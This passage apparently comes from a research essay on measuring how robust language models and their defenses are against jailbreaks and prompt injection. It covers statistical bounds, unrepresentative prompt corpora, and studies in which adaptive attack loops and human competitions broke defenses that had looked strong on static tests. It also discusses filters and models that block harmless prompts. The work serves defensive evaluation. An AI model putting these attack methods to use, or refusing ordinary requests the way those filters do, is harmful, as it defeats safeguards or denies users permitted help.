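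Unlike the other methods, the Bayesian method gives a 95% interval that has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, for anyone who accepts the prior. But accepting the uniform prior means believing, before the test, that there was a 50% chance the attacks' true success rate was above 50%. Winkler and colleagues show that when there are no successes, even priors that statisticians regard as neutral can give very different upper limits. For 0 successes in 20 trials, the 95% upper limit can be anywhere from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on the prior.

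They prefer a prior based on what people know. In the contrast agent example, they start by expecting the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of what the rule of three gives. Most of that reduction comes from the prior. A developer could likewise base a prior on an earlier model's record, but would have to tell readers, because a low limit would then partly reflect that record.

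### Prompts that succeed or fail together

So far each prompt has counted as separate evidence. But people who build corpora often write a few templates and insert many requests into each, or paraphrase one attack 20 times. A model that resists a template with one request in it will probably resist it with the next, so the 20th failed attack adds much less evidence than the first. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage.

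The usual correction estimates an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts in each family, and $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated. $\rho$ is 0 when results from the same family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 when a family's prompts all succeed or all fail.

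For 520 prompts in 26 families of 20, with $\rho$ = 0.5, the denominator is 10.5, so the effective sample size is about 50. If no attacks succeed, the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 6%. Weak correlation also matters if the families are large. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 and $\rho$ = 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal one.

Pratap and colleagues' audit produced 13,800 records from only 100 prompts by running them against combinations of six models and six defenses. One of the defenses, a perplexity filter, flags prompts whose text looks statistically unusual. It detected none of the attacks in 3,000 records. If those were 3,000 independent trials, the upper bound on the filter's detection rate would be 0.1%. But they contain at most 100 different prompts, and if the filter always gives the same result for the same text, the bound is 3.0%. The filter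 looks poor on either figure, but when no attacks succeed, the same thirtyfold difference in the bound on the attack success rate could determine whether a developer meets a target.

The figure of 6% is only an approximation. The correction comes from a formula for the variance of an average, and getting the variance right doesn't guarantee the right probability of a clean run. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula at all, since 49.5 is not a number of trials that anybody could run. Kaur's preferred alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and treats prompts as independent once that rate is fixed. For $\rho$ = 0.5 and an average rate of $p$, the probability that all 20 prompts in a family fail works out to a simple product, and the bound for 26 families solves

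$$\left[\prod_{j=1}^{20}\left(1-\frac{p}{j}\right)\right]^{26} = 0.05$$

The answer is about 3.2%. That is more than five times the bound for independent prompts, but only about half the rough figure.

The beta distribution is an assumption. If the model instead either resists every prompt in a family or fails on about half of them, the bound with the same $\rho$ is 5.8%. The beta model includes many families with low but nonzero rates, and 20 prompts would probably expose some of them, so a clean run rules out more under that model. A clean run provides no evidence about which model is closer to the truth.

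The tester also can't estimate $\rho$ from a clean run, because all the results are the same. Under Kaur's reporting template, the tester gives either an estimate from the run or an upper limit, so a clean run leaves only the upper limit. The cautious choice is $\rho$ = 1, which means counting families instead of prompts. With 26 clean families, the bound is 10.9%. A tester who finds that too pessimistic could run the same corpus on a weaker model, where some attacks succeed, and measure the correlation there. This is better than guessing, although results within a family may be correlated on a weak model but not on a strong one.

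### What counts as one trial

Computing a bound also requires counting successes and trials in the same unit. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, released in 2023, describes a test on 328 held-out prompts in which an automated evaluation judged the model's response more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. If each prompt counts as one trial, the rate is 4 of 328, or 1.2%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

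But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, and the number of harmful ones isn't in the card. If a prompt counted as soon as one of its five responses looked worse than the refusal, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. If the evaluation averaged over the five, some prompts that passed may also have produced harmful responses, and those limits no longer hold. Kaur adds that the card describes one of the four prompts as disrupting the model in about half of its responses. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would be a mistake because it mixes a count of prompts with a count of responses.

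Other scoring rules make the ASR lower. *The Great Pretender* (2026) defines a prompt's success by its results over several evaluations, and notes that the ASR can fall sharply as the number of evaluations rises from 1 to 10, because the stricter threshold removes prompts that had succeeded by luck. In the strictest case, where all ten responses must comply, a prompt that works half the time would count as a success about once in 1,000 tests. Zero successes under that rule would be good evidence that the corpus contains no reliable attacks, but would do very little to rule out useful attacks that work less often.

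In an adaptive test, the whole campaign has to count as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial, as Kaur argues, and an independent repeat means starting again with a different operator or random seed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested a defense that checks each of an agent's tool calls just before it runs. They report that a small adaptive search succeeded on none of 30 targets, each an action the user had not authorized. The result is 0 of 30 however many queries the search made, so the upper bound on the success rate is 9.5%. This bound applies to targets like those 30 and to a search of that size.

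Developers rarely publish enough for readers to do these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

### Comparing two systems

Showing that a new model is harder to attack than the old one takes far more data than showing that either has a low success rate. Excluding a rate of 1% for a single model took 299 prompts. Suppose the true rates are 1% for the old model and 0.5% for the new one. AdvBench's 520 prompts should then produce about five successes on the old model and two or three on the new one, and a gap that small often arises by chance. Kaur calculates that the test has a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 4,670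 if the developer also wants to be able to detect a change for the worse.

If three attacks out of 520 succeed against an old model and none succeed against a new one, that is only weak evidence that the new model is more robust. If the models were equally vulnerable and three attacks succeeded in total, all three would be against the old model about one time in eight. With no successes against the new model, there would have to be at least five against the old one to bring that chance below 5%.

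A fixed prompt corpus helps here because both models receive the same prompts, so the developer can look only at the prompts that work on one model and not the other. In the best case, every attack that works on the new model also works on the old one, and about 1,300 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 1% to 0.5%. If different attacks work on each model, pairing the prompts helps very little.

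Using upper bounds in comparisons is also risky. If no attack succeeded against the old model on 80 prompts, a developer might cautiously take its success rate to be the upper bound of 3.7%. A new model with an ASR of 2% would then look like an improvement, even though some attacks on it succeeded and none on the old model did. Winkler and colleagues ran into a similar problem when a newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false positive rate made a false alarm seem more likely, so it put the chance that she had the disorder at only 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate.

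## Which attackers the prompts in a corpus represent

An upper confidence bound applies only to the source the tester drew the prompts from, so it can't support premise C, that the prompts represent the attacks of concern. Here $Q$ denotes that source and $P$ denotes the attacks that people actually send.

Suppose there are only two families of attack. An old family never works on the system, and a new one works half the time. The new family makes up 0.1% of $Q$ but 80% of $P$. The success rates are then

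$$\text{over } Q:\ 0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.05\%$$

$$\text{over } P:\ 0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

A test of 1,000 prompts from $Q$ has a 61% chance of producing no successful attacks, which would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. That bound is correct for $Q$, but real attackers succeed more than 100 times as often. If $Q$ contained no prompts from the new family, none of even a million prompts would succeed.

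To say anything about $P$, as Kaur points out, the tester has to assume something that links it to $Q$. For example, suppose that no kind of attack is more than $c$ times as common in $P$ as in $Q$, and that each kind works equally often in both. Then

$$\text{rate over } P \le c \times \text{rate over } Q$$

With $c$ = 10, a bound of 0.3% becomes 3%. In the example above, $c$ is 800 and the bound becomes 240%, which sets no limit because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Testers rarely know $c$, because they would need to know what attackers send to work it out.

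Kaur compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from ordinary users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the queries. Attacks should look different from ordinary questions, so this doesn't by itself show a flaw in the benchmarks. The useful comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks. A provider could privately compare the benchmarks with attacks in its own logs, but only those it noticed.

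### How a corpus falls behind

A prompt usually gets into a corpus because it once worked on some model. If the prompt is public, the provider can find it and train the next model to refuse it, or add a filter that blocks it. When the prompt then fails, the tester learns that the patch works. This is evidence of robustness against attackers who send that prompt, but weaker evidence of robustness against other attackers.

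*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models. The paper interprets this as a sign of better safety training, but it could also mean that developers had only learned to stop those particular methods. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) found that the older attacks it tried on GPT-5.6 Sol either failed or were blocked before reaching the model, while a newer attack sometimes worked.

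Training a defense on known attacks can have the same effect as patching. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) notes that some well-known defenses learn from a fixed mix of templates, and that other kinds of attack get past them. When the researchers added examples from an automated attacker to the training data, success rates fell for attacks like those in the data but not for strategies left out of it, because the attacker had mostly produced variations on two templates.

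More varied training attacks seem to help guards, models that screen for harmful content, resist unfamiliar attacks. *DARWIN* (2026) tested guards on attack families left out of their training. Attacks succeeded 49% of the time against a guard trained on a fixed pool of 50 strategies. The rate fell to 38% when the pool grew to 200, and to 26% when the new strategies also took account of the guard's current weaknesses. Even the best of these guards would look much stronger on a corpus of familiar attacks than on unfamiliar ones.

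A detector can also learn features of a dataset that are unrelated to attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses 17 datasets to test classifiers that flag malicious prompts. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier could score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. The researchers check for this by leaving one whole dataset out of training, then testing on it. If a tester instead pools the datasets and sets aside a random tenth of the prompts, the classifier will already have trained on others from the same datasets.

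### A filter that did badly on new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that decide whether to block a prompt. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate of them, classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. All nine models for which Young reports separate results on the two sets did worse on the new prompts.

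About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so overall accuracy doesn't measure quite the same thing in each set. But the harmful prompts can be separated out using Young's tables. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It got 49 of the new prompts right, and at most ten of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 29% to 36%, compared with about 90% of the public ones. The difference in the share of harmless prompts therefore explains almost none of the drop in accuracy. Chance doesn't explain it either, since Young puts the margin of error for the new set at about eight percentage points.

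The difference in difficulty between the two sets of prompts is a more serious problem for the comparison. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while most of the new ones present the request as research, business or customer service. Some of Young's published examples are arguably not attacks. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks how an organization would detect a disinformation campaign. A filter may be right to let these through. Young reports that the people who labeled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, but they could all have applied too strict a standard.

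Young suggests that the models may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. A better test would use new prompts in the same style as the public ones. If accuracy dropped on those too, the models had probably memorized the public prompts. If it held up, the prompts in Young's set were harder or more ambiguous.

The study also shows that a test made up almost entirely of attacks can make an overcautious filter look robust. The two models whose accuracy fell least, by 6.5 and 9.9 points, blocked about a third of the harmless prompts, while none of the others blocked more than 12%. Young suggests these two may be better choices where new attacks are likely, but a filter that blocks many prompts of every kind will catch some new attacks without recognizing them.

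Premise C doesn't depend much on whether the cause was memorization or difficulty. If real attackers disguise their requests as business or research, a high score on the public prompts overstates how well the filter will stop them. The mislabeled prompts make this overstatement look larger than it is. A prompt that gets past the filter must also get past the model behind it, which Young didn't test.

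### Two models with the same clean run

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares two forms of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the same request asked plainly. Both forms used the same fixed pool of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a role-play jailbreak.

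In the offline method, the original model answers each plain request once, usually with a refusal, and the new model is trained to give that answer to the jailbreak. In the on-policy method, the new model writes its own responses to the jailbreak throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model is given only the plain request and scores each word of the response by how likely it would have been to write that word.

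The researchers then tested both methods on requests they had left out of training. The static attacks were role-play jailbreaks from the same pool, one for each request. For the adaptive attacks, they trained a separate attacker model against each target and gave it up to 40 attempts per request. The table shows the share of requests on which an attack succeeded.

| Model | Static, offline training | Adaptive, offline training | Static, on-policy training | Adaptive, on-policy training |
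|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 16.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 12.0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |

No static attack succeeded against either version of Qwen3-4B, so the static test did not distinguish them. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 14 of 83 requests against one version and on none against the other. Some of the 14 successes may have come from the adaptive attacker's extra attempts rather than from better attacks, but it had the same number of attempts against both versions.

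The on-policy results also show that a defense trained on a fixed pool can work on attacks outside that pool. How far outside is unclear, because the adaptive attacker started from examples of the same role-play jailbreaks used in training, and Han and colleagues didn't test attacks of a completely different type.

Gpt-oss-20b's score on a math test fell from 90.6% to 6.8% after offline training, so its attack success rates of zero may partly reflect a general loss of ability. After on-policy training, it still scored 88.4% on the math test.

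A static test can rank two defenses in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared the offline method with one that trains the model's internal activations instead of its answers. On a public set of static prompt injections against gpt-oss-20b, the offline method had an ASR of 4.4%, compared with 29.6% for the activation method. Against an adaptive attacker, the offline method did worse, at 57.4% compared with 37.0%. The adaptive test used a different benchmark, which may account for some of the reversal.

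### A benchmark with secret attacks

Keeping a corpus secret is one way to stop developers from tuning their models to it. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, did this in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight systems 264 harmful requests, divided equally among 11 types of harm. They sent each request first as written and then rewritten using jailbreak techniques that they don't disclose. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% after the rewriting.

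That average depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks, direct overrides and small text changes did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. If the benchmark had contained only the weaker categories, the attacks would have seemed to make little difference.

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave unsafe responses less often, on average, to the jailbreaks in the test than to plain requests. They may have refused because they recognized an attack's wording or layout, without considering the request inside. A developer can train a model to do this by showing it many known jailbreaks. The model will then refuse a dangerous request inside a familiar role-play template, and may also refuse a request for a cake recipe inside the same template. Its attack success rate on known templates will be low, but this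 is weak evidence of how it will respond to a template it doesn't recognize.

Maple and colleagues list other possible explanations. The systems may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, as happened with some of the translated prompts in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The judge may also have missed unsafe content in coded or unusual responses. The researchers can't yet tell which is right, but in future work they may test separately for refusals triggered by the form of an attack. One simple test would put harmless requests into the same templates. A system that refused those too would probably be reacting to the template.

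The judge's measured error rates can't be applied to the benchmark. On responses that people had labeled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would have flagged more than a third of the benchmark responses even if all of them were safe. It flagged 11.08% and 18.65%, so its false-alarm rate there must have been lower, and its error rates may also have differed between plain and rewritten requests.

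Another possibility is that the attacks suited older or smaller models better. The researchers chose the settings for each attack that had the highest success rates on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the systems that did better under attack are later models from the developers of Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1. Unsafe responses rose by about 21 percentage points on average among the three smaller systems in the benchmark, which implies that the average change for the five larger ones was close to zero. With so few systems, nobody can say whether the larger models are more robust or the attacks were a poor match for them.

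Secrecy prevents a developer from training on the exact prompts and makes it harder to tune a model to the judge, but it doesn't make the prompts representative. The seed prompts come from a public practice set, although MLCommons plans to switch to a private one. The techniques come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a developer can train on the same techniques without seeing the test. MLCommons doesn't develop new techniques, so attackers with unpublished ones are outside the benchmark's scope.

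Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how closely the prompts match what real attackers send, because they can see only the broad categories of attack. MLCommons partly addresses this by letting authorized auditors and researchers see the evidence. It is also hard to keep prompts secret from the company whose model is being tested, because a test of a commercial service normally sends every prompt to its provider. MLCommons used only open-weight models in this release, partly to control who retained the prompts. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain private corpora under controlled access. These bodies would still have to replace the prompts as attacks changed.

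### Attackers who only copy

The best defense of premise C is that many attackers only paste in other people's jailbreaks. For them, $P$ consists of public prompts, so a corpus of public prompts may be close to the right population. A developer worried mainly about casual misuse could then reasonably take a clean run as evidence that most such attempts will fail.

Some evidence suggests that people do attack this way. In a user study, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 41 participants, or 95.3% of those in the "Expert" groups, imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree, often reusing keywords such as the names of imaginary AI models. But someone who imitates a prompt may change its wording, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. A corpus may therefore contain the original prompt but not the reworded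 version that works.

If half of all attackers who copy prompts use the same one, that prompt should also carry half the weight in an estimate of their success rate. A corpus that includes it once among 1,000 prompts gives it a weight of only 0.1%. The tester can correct this by weighting each prompt by how often people use it, if that information is available.

Even with perfect weights, the estimate can quickly become outdated. Suppose the public prompts work 0.1% of the time, and one skilled attacker posts a new prompt that works half the time. If a fifth of the copying attackers switch to it, which takes no skill, their overall success rate rises to about 10%, while the ASR on the old corpus stays at 0.1%. Developing a new prompt may also be cheap, since FAR.AI needed only $58 to find its universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. So even a developer who worries only about attackers who copy prompts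 has to consider the skilled attackers who write them.

Patching the new prompt quickly may be enough if the harm from a few days of successful attacks is tolerable, but the defense then depends on how fast the developer finds new prompts as well as on the corpus. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreak prompts in its 2023 data usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. A tester who collected prompts from websites once a month could miss a typical new prompt for more than seven weeks.

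Watching Reddit and Discord directly would shorten the delay, but not for every prompt. The researchers found people on Discord asking others not to post their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

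## How success rates change when attackers adapt to the defense

The people who write the jailbreaks that others copy usually try a prompt, look at the response and change the prompt. Premise D, that attackers will not change their attacks to suit the defense, assumes that nobody does this to the system being tested. When researchers have done it, success rates have usually risen, sometimes from zero to well over half, though a few defenses have held up.

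### Choosing the attack after seeing the defense

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them by how the target responds, selects the most promising ones and updates the approach before proposing more. A person can run this loop by hand, or a program can run it many times, with one language model writing the candidates and another grading the results.

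The loop changes the quantity that the test measures. A static test counts how many of the stored prompts work. An adaptive attacker who can send $B$ prompts for each of $G$ goals needs only one prompt per goal to work, so with the judge $J$ and the model $M$ as before, an adaptive test measures

$$\text{adaptive ASR} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\ \max_{t\le B}\ J\big(x_{g,t},\, M(x_{g,t})\big)$$

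where $x_{g,t}$ is the attacker's $t$-th prompt for goal $g$ and may depend on all the earlier responses. The static ASR is the success rate of attacks that somebody chose without seeing the system. The adaptive ASR is how often a search of a given size finds an attack that works. An upper confidence bound on the static ASR therefore puts no limit on the adaptive one. If a stored attack fails on all 80 goals, the bound of 3.7% can be perfectly correct for that attack while a search succeeds on 60 of the 80.

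An adaptive test usually gives the attacker more attempts, newly written prompts and feedback from the target. Only the feedback requires access to the target. A tester could get the other two with a fixed corpus by writing several new prompts for each goal, so it matters how much each of the three raises the success rate.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Earlier work on image classifiers ran into the same problem. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often invisibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many defenses reported high robustness against fixed attacks, then broke once somebody adapted the attack to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described one cause in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Attacks use gradients to work out how to change each pixel. Some defenses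 scrambled the gradients without removing the underlying weakness, so attacks designed around the scrambling still worked when standard attacks failed.

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Adaptive tests can also be too weak, and developers who hope their defense works may stop attacking it too soon.

Nasr and colleagues explain that an algorithm that needs little compute breaks most image classifier defenses far more effectively than a person could. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people routinely do better. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

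### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 defenses, each with the method they thought most likely to work. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses.

| Type of defense | Defenses | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 99%, 95%, 98% |
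| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| A filter that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 90%, 94%, 71%, 90% |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | over 80%, 95% |

The tests used different benchmarks and models, so readers can't use the table to rank the defenses. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

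Against jailbreak defenses, Nasr and colleagues mostly used an attacker model that learned from its own results. It ran 32 sessions for each goal, with five attempts in each. Against agent defenses, they ran an automated search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs a user's task with an attacker's. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of earlier attempts and their results and wrote new candidates, and a second model graded the progress from 1 to 10. The search stopped after 800 queries per case. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain the high success rates.

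Knowing how a defense works could help an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about this check and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

### How well static rates predicted adaptive rates

For the agent tests, Nasr and colleagues also report the static rate, which is how often AgentDojo's own stored attack succeeded. They give the static and adaptive rates for 32 pairs, each combining one of four models with one of seven defenses or no defense. The results below are sorted by static rate.

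| Static success rate | Number of pairs | Adaptive success rate | Average adaptive rate | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 47% to 89% | 69% | 20 to 110 |
| 1% to 15% | 8 | 61% to 99% | 90% | 30 to 70 |
| Over 20% | 12 | 82% to 100% | 96% | 13 to 22 |

The static rate was somewhat informative. Pairs that completely resisted the stored attack also resisted the search more often, and when the search did succeed against them, it typically needed several times as many queries. But a developer who concluded from a 0% rate that attacks would rarely work would have been badly wrong in all 12 cases.

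Eight of the 12 zeros came from GPT-5 Mini and reflect the model rather than the defenses, because the stored attack never worked on it, even without a defense. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defense, so the static test would not have helped a developer choose a defense for that model. A static rate of 1% was also a poor guide, since the search succeeded on 61% of cases for one pair with that rate and 99% for the other.

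This comparison is fair only if both rates come from the same cases, which Nasr and colleagues imply but don't state. The static rates might instead cover the whole benchmark. AgentDojo has 629 attack cases, so a rate that rounds to 0% would allow at most three successes. Even if all three were among the 80 cases used for the search, the static rate on those 80 would be below 4%, so the gap for the 12 static rates reported as 0% is real either way.

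A better reason for caution is that the static rate comes from a single template, which Ma and colleagues describe as a blunt command. A large and varied corpus would probably have found more successful attacks. The table shows how misleading a weak static test can be, but a good one might be less misleading.

### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for 40 challenges built from AgentDojo cases, and the researchers didn't tell them which agents had a defense. After each submission, participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls and whether the attack had worked.

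Participants beat every challenge, although most submissions failed. For five of the defenses, Nasr and colleagues report the share of submissions that succeeded against each model. That share was below 5% in 18 of 30 pairs of defense and model. With Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, it was 0.2% or 0.3%, depending on how much reasoning the model did, so one could truthfully say that the agent stopped more than 99% of attacks by motivated people. Three pairs show a rate of 0.0%, which presumably means that fewer than one submission in 2,000 succeeded.

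The rate per submission is also a poor measure of whether a defense helps. In 17 of the 30 pairs, it was higher with the defense than without it. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Spotlighting probably didn't make the agent easier to attack. The rate depends on who entered each challenge and how long they kept going, and Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced participants and people who spam submissions can lower it. The scoring rules could raise it, because they rewarded short prompts, which gave people who had already succeeded a reason to submit more versions.

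The competition and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios. For each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison is uneven because up to several hundred people attacked each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A widely used product faces many attackers and has to withstand the best of them on each task, so the participants' combined rate of 100% is more relevant to it.

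### A smaller search with less feedback

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses against a much more limited attacker. Their program, AutoDojo, revises each prompt injection over six rounds. The only feedback it gets is the number of times each version succeeded. A real attacker could often get this number too, for example by counting the payments that arrive. The program's input doesn't include which defense is present or exactly what the user asked for. The table shows results for the older model GPT-4o-mini on 389 cases.

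| Defense | Static success rate | Adaptive success rate | User tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

No attack succeeded against PIGuard or CaMeL in any of the 389 cases. If the cases had been independent trials, the upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would have been 0.8% for each defense. The adaptive attacker then succeeded in more than a quarter of cases against PIGuard and in none against CaMeL.

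PIGuard is a classifier that flags text resembling an injected instruction. Ma and colleagues ran it on each sentence the agent was about to read and removed the ones it flagged. The stored attack is an obvious command, so most of it never reached the agent. In one case they describe, the adaptive version looked like ordinary information in a bill, contained no obvious command, and passed through unchanged. The static rate of zero showed that PIGuard catches text that reads like a command. CaMeL, Progent and ROPE instead restrict what the agent can do, regardless of the text it reads.

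With no defense, the adaptive rate is lower than the static one. Ma and colleagues required the search to return a new text even when the stored one worked better, because they wanted to measure what adaptation adds. A real attacker would keep whichever worked, so the true success rate is at least the higher of the two rates.

The adaptive rates for PIGuard were lower on the other four models, between 0.8% and 10.5%. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, the static rate was 0.3% and the adaptive rate was 1.8%. So a low static rate sometimes goes with a low adaptive rate, at least when the search is this small. Nasr and colleagues' larger search got past PIGuard in 49% to 71% of cases. The difference may partly reflect their different models and cases, but an adaptive success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried, so it means little unless the report describes that effort.

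### Extra attempts or feedback

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tried to separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. They first sent each of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench once to two small open models. Then they gave an attacker model up to ten attempts at each request and let it read the responses.

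On Llama 3.1 8B, two simple defenses performed similarly in the static test. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against a reminder to behave safely and 7.0% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks the user's message as data to be treated with caution. With ten attempts, the rates were 16.3% and 31.3%, so a developer who picked the defense with the lower static rate would have chosen the one that attackers beat about twice as often. A third defense combined both ideas and had the model check its own answer before releasing it. The attack success rate against it rose from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama, but from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen2.5 7B, which was apparently worse at recognizing its own harmful answers.

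To test the effect of feedback, Bayoumi and colleagues took 100 of the requests and hid Qwen's responses from the attacker, telling it only that each attempt had failed. With no defense, the static prompts had succeeded on 33 of these requests. The attacker succeeded on 70 without seeing the responses and 72 when it could read them. With the combined defense, the figures were 11, 41 and 48. Most of the increase over the static prompts therefore came from making ten different attempts. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from reading the responses, particularly for the defended model.

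The attacker that couldn't see the model's responses could have written its ten prompts for each request before the test. The attack stopped at the first success, so the attacker could assume in advance that any later prompt would be used only if the earlier ones had failed. A fixed corpus with ten varied, newly written prompts per goal, scored by goal, would therefore have found most of what the adaptive attacker found. This suggests that part of the gap between static and adaptive results is due to corpora with too few varied prompts per goal, although the evidence comes from one small model and a fairly weak attacker.

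*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could see earlier responses, but the defending model treated each message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first message and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Fifteen independent attempts that each worked 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 14% of cases, so extra attempts, even without adaptation, might account for much of the increase. They would account for less than this calculation suggests because some scenarios were much easier than others. In one, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4.

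Jain and colleagues also found that three attacker models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. A developer who tests with only one attacker model may therefore miss more than half of the attacks that several would find together.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a much larger test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The static attacks applied six kinds of disguise, such as encodings and role-play templates, to each of 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed. The static attacks succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An adaptive search, which explores several lines of attack and drops the weak ones, succeeded for 8.52% of requests on Opus 4.8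 and 5.02% on Fable 5.

The static rates count each of the six attempts separately, while the adaptive rates count requests. The static rates per request would be at most 1.0% and 0.2%, which assumes every success was on a different request. The adaptive rates are still about 8 and 23 times higher.

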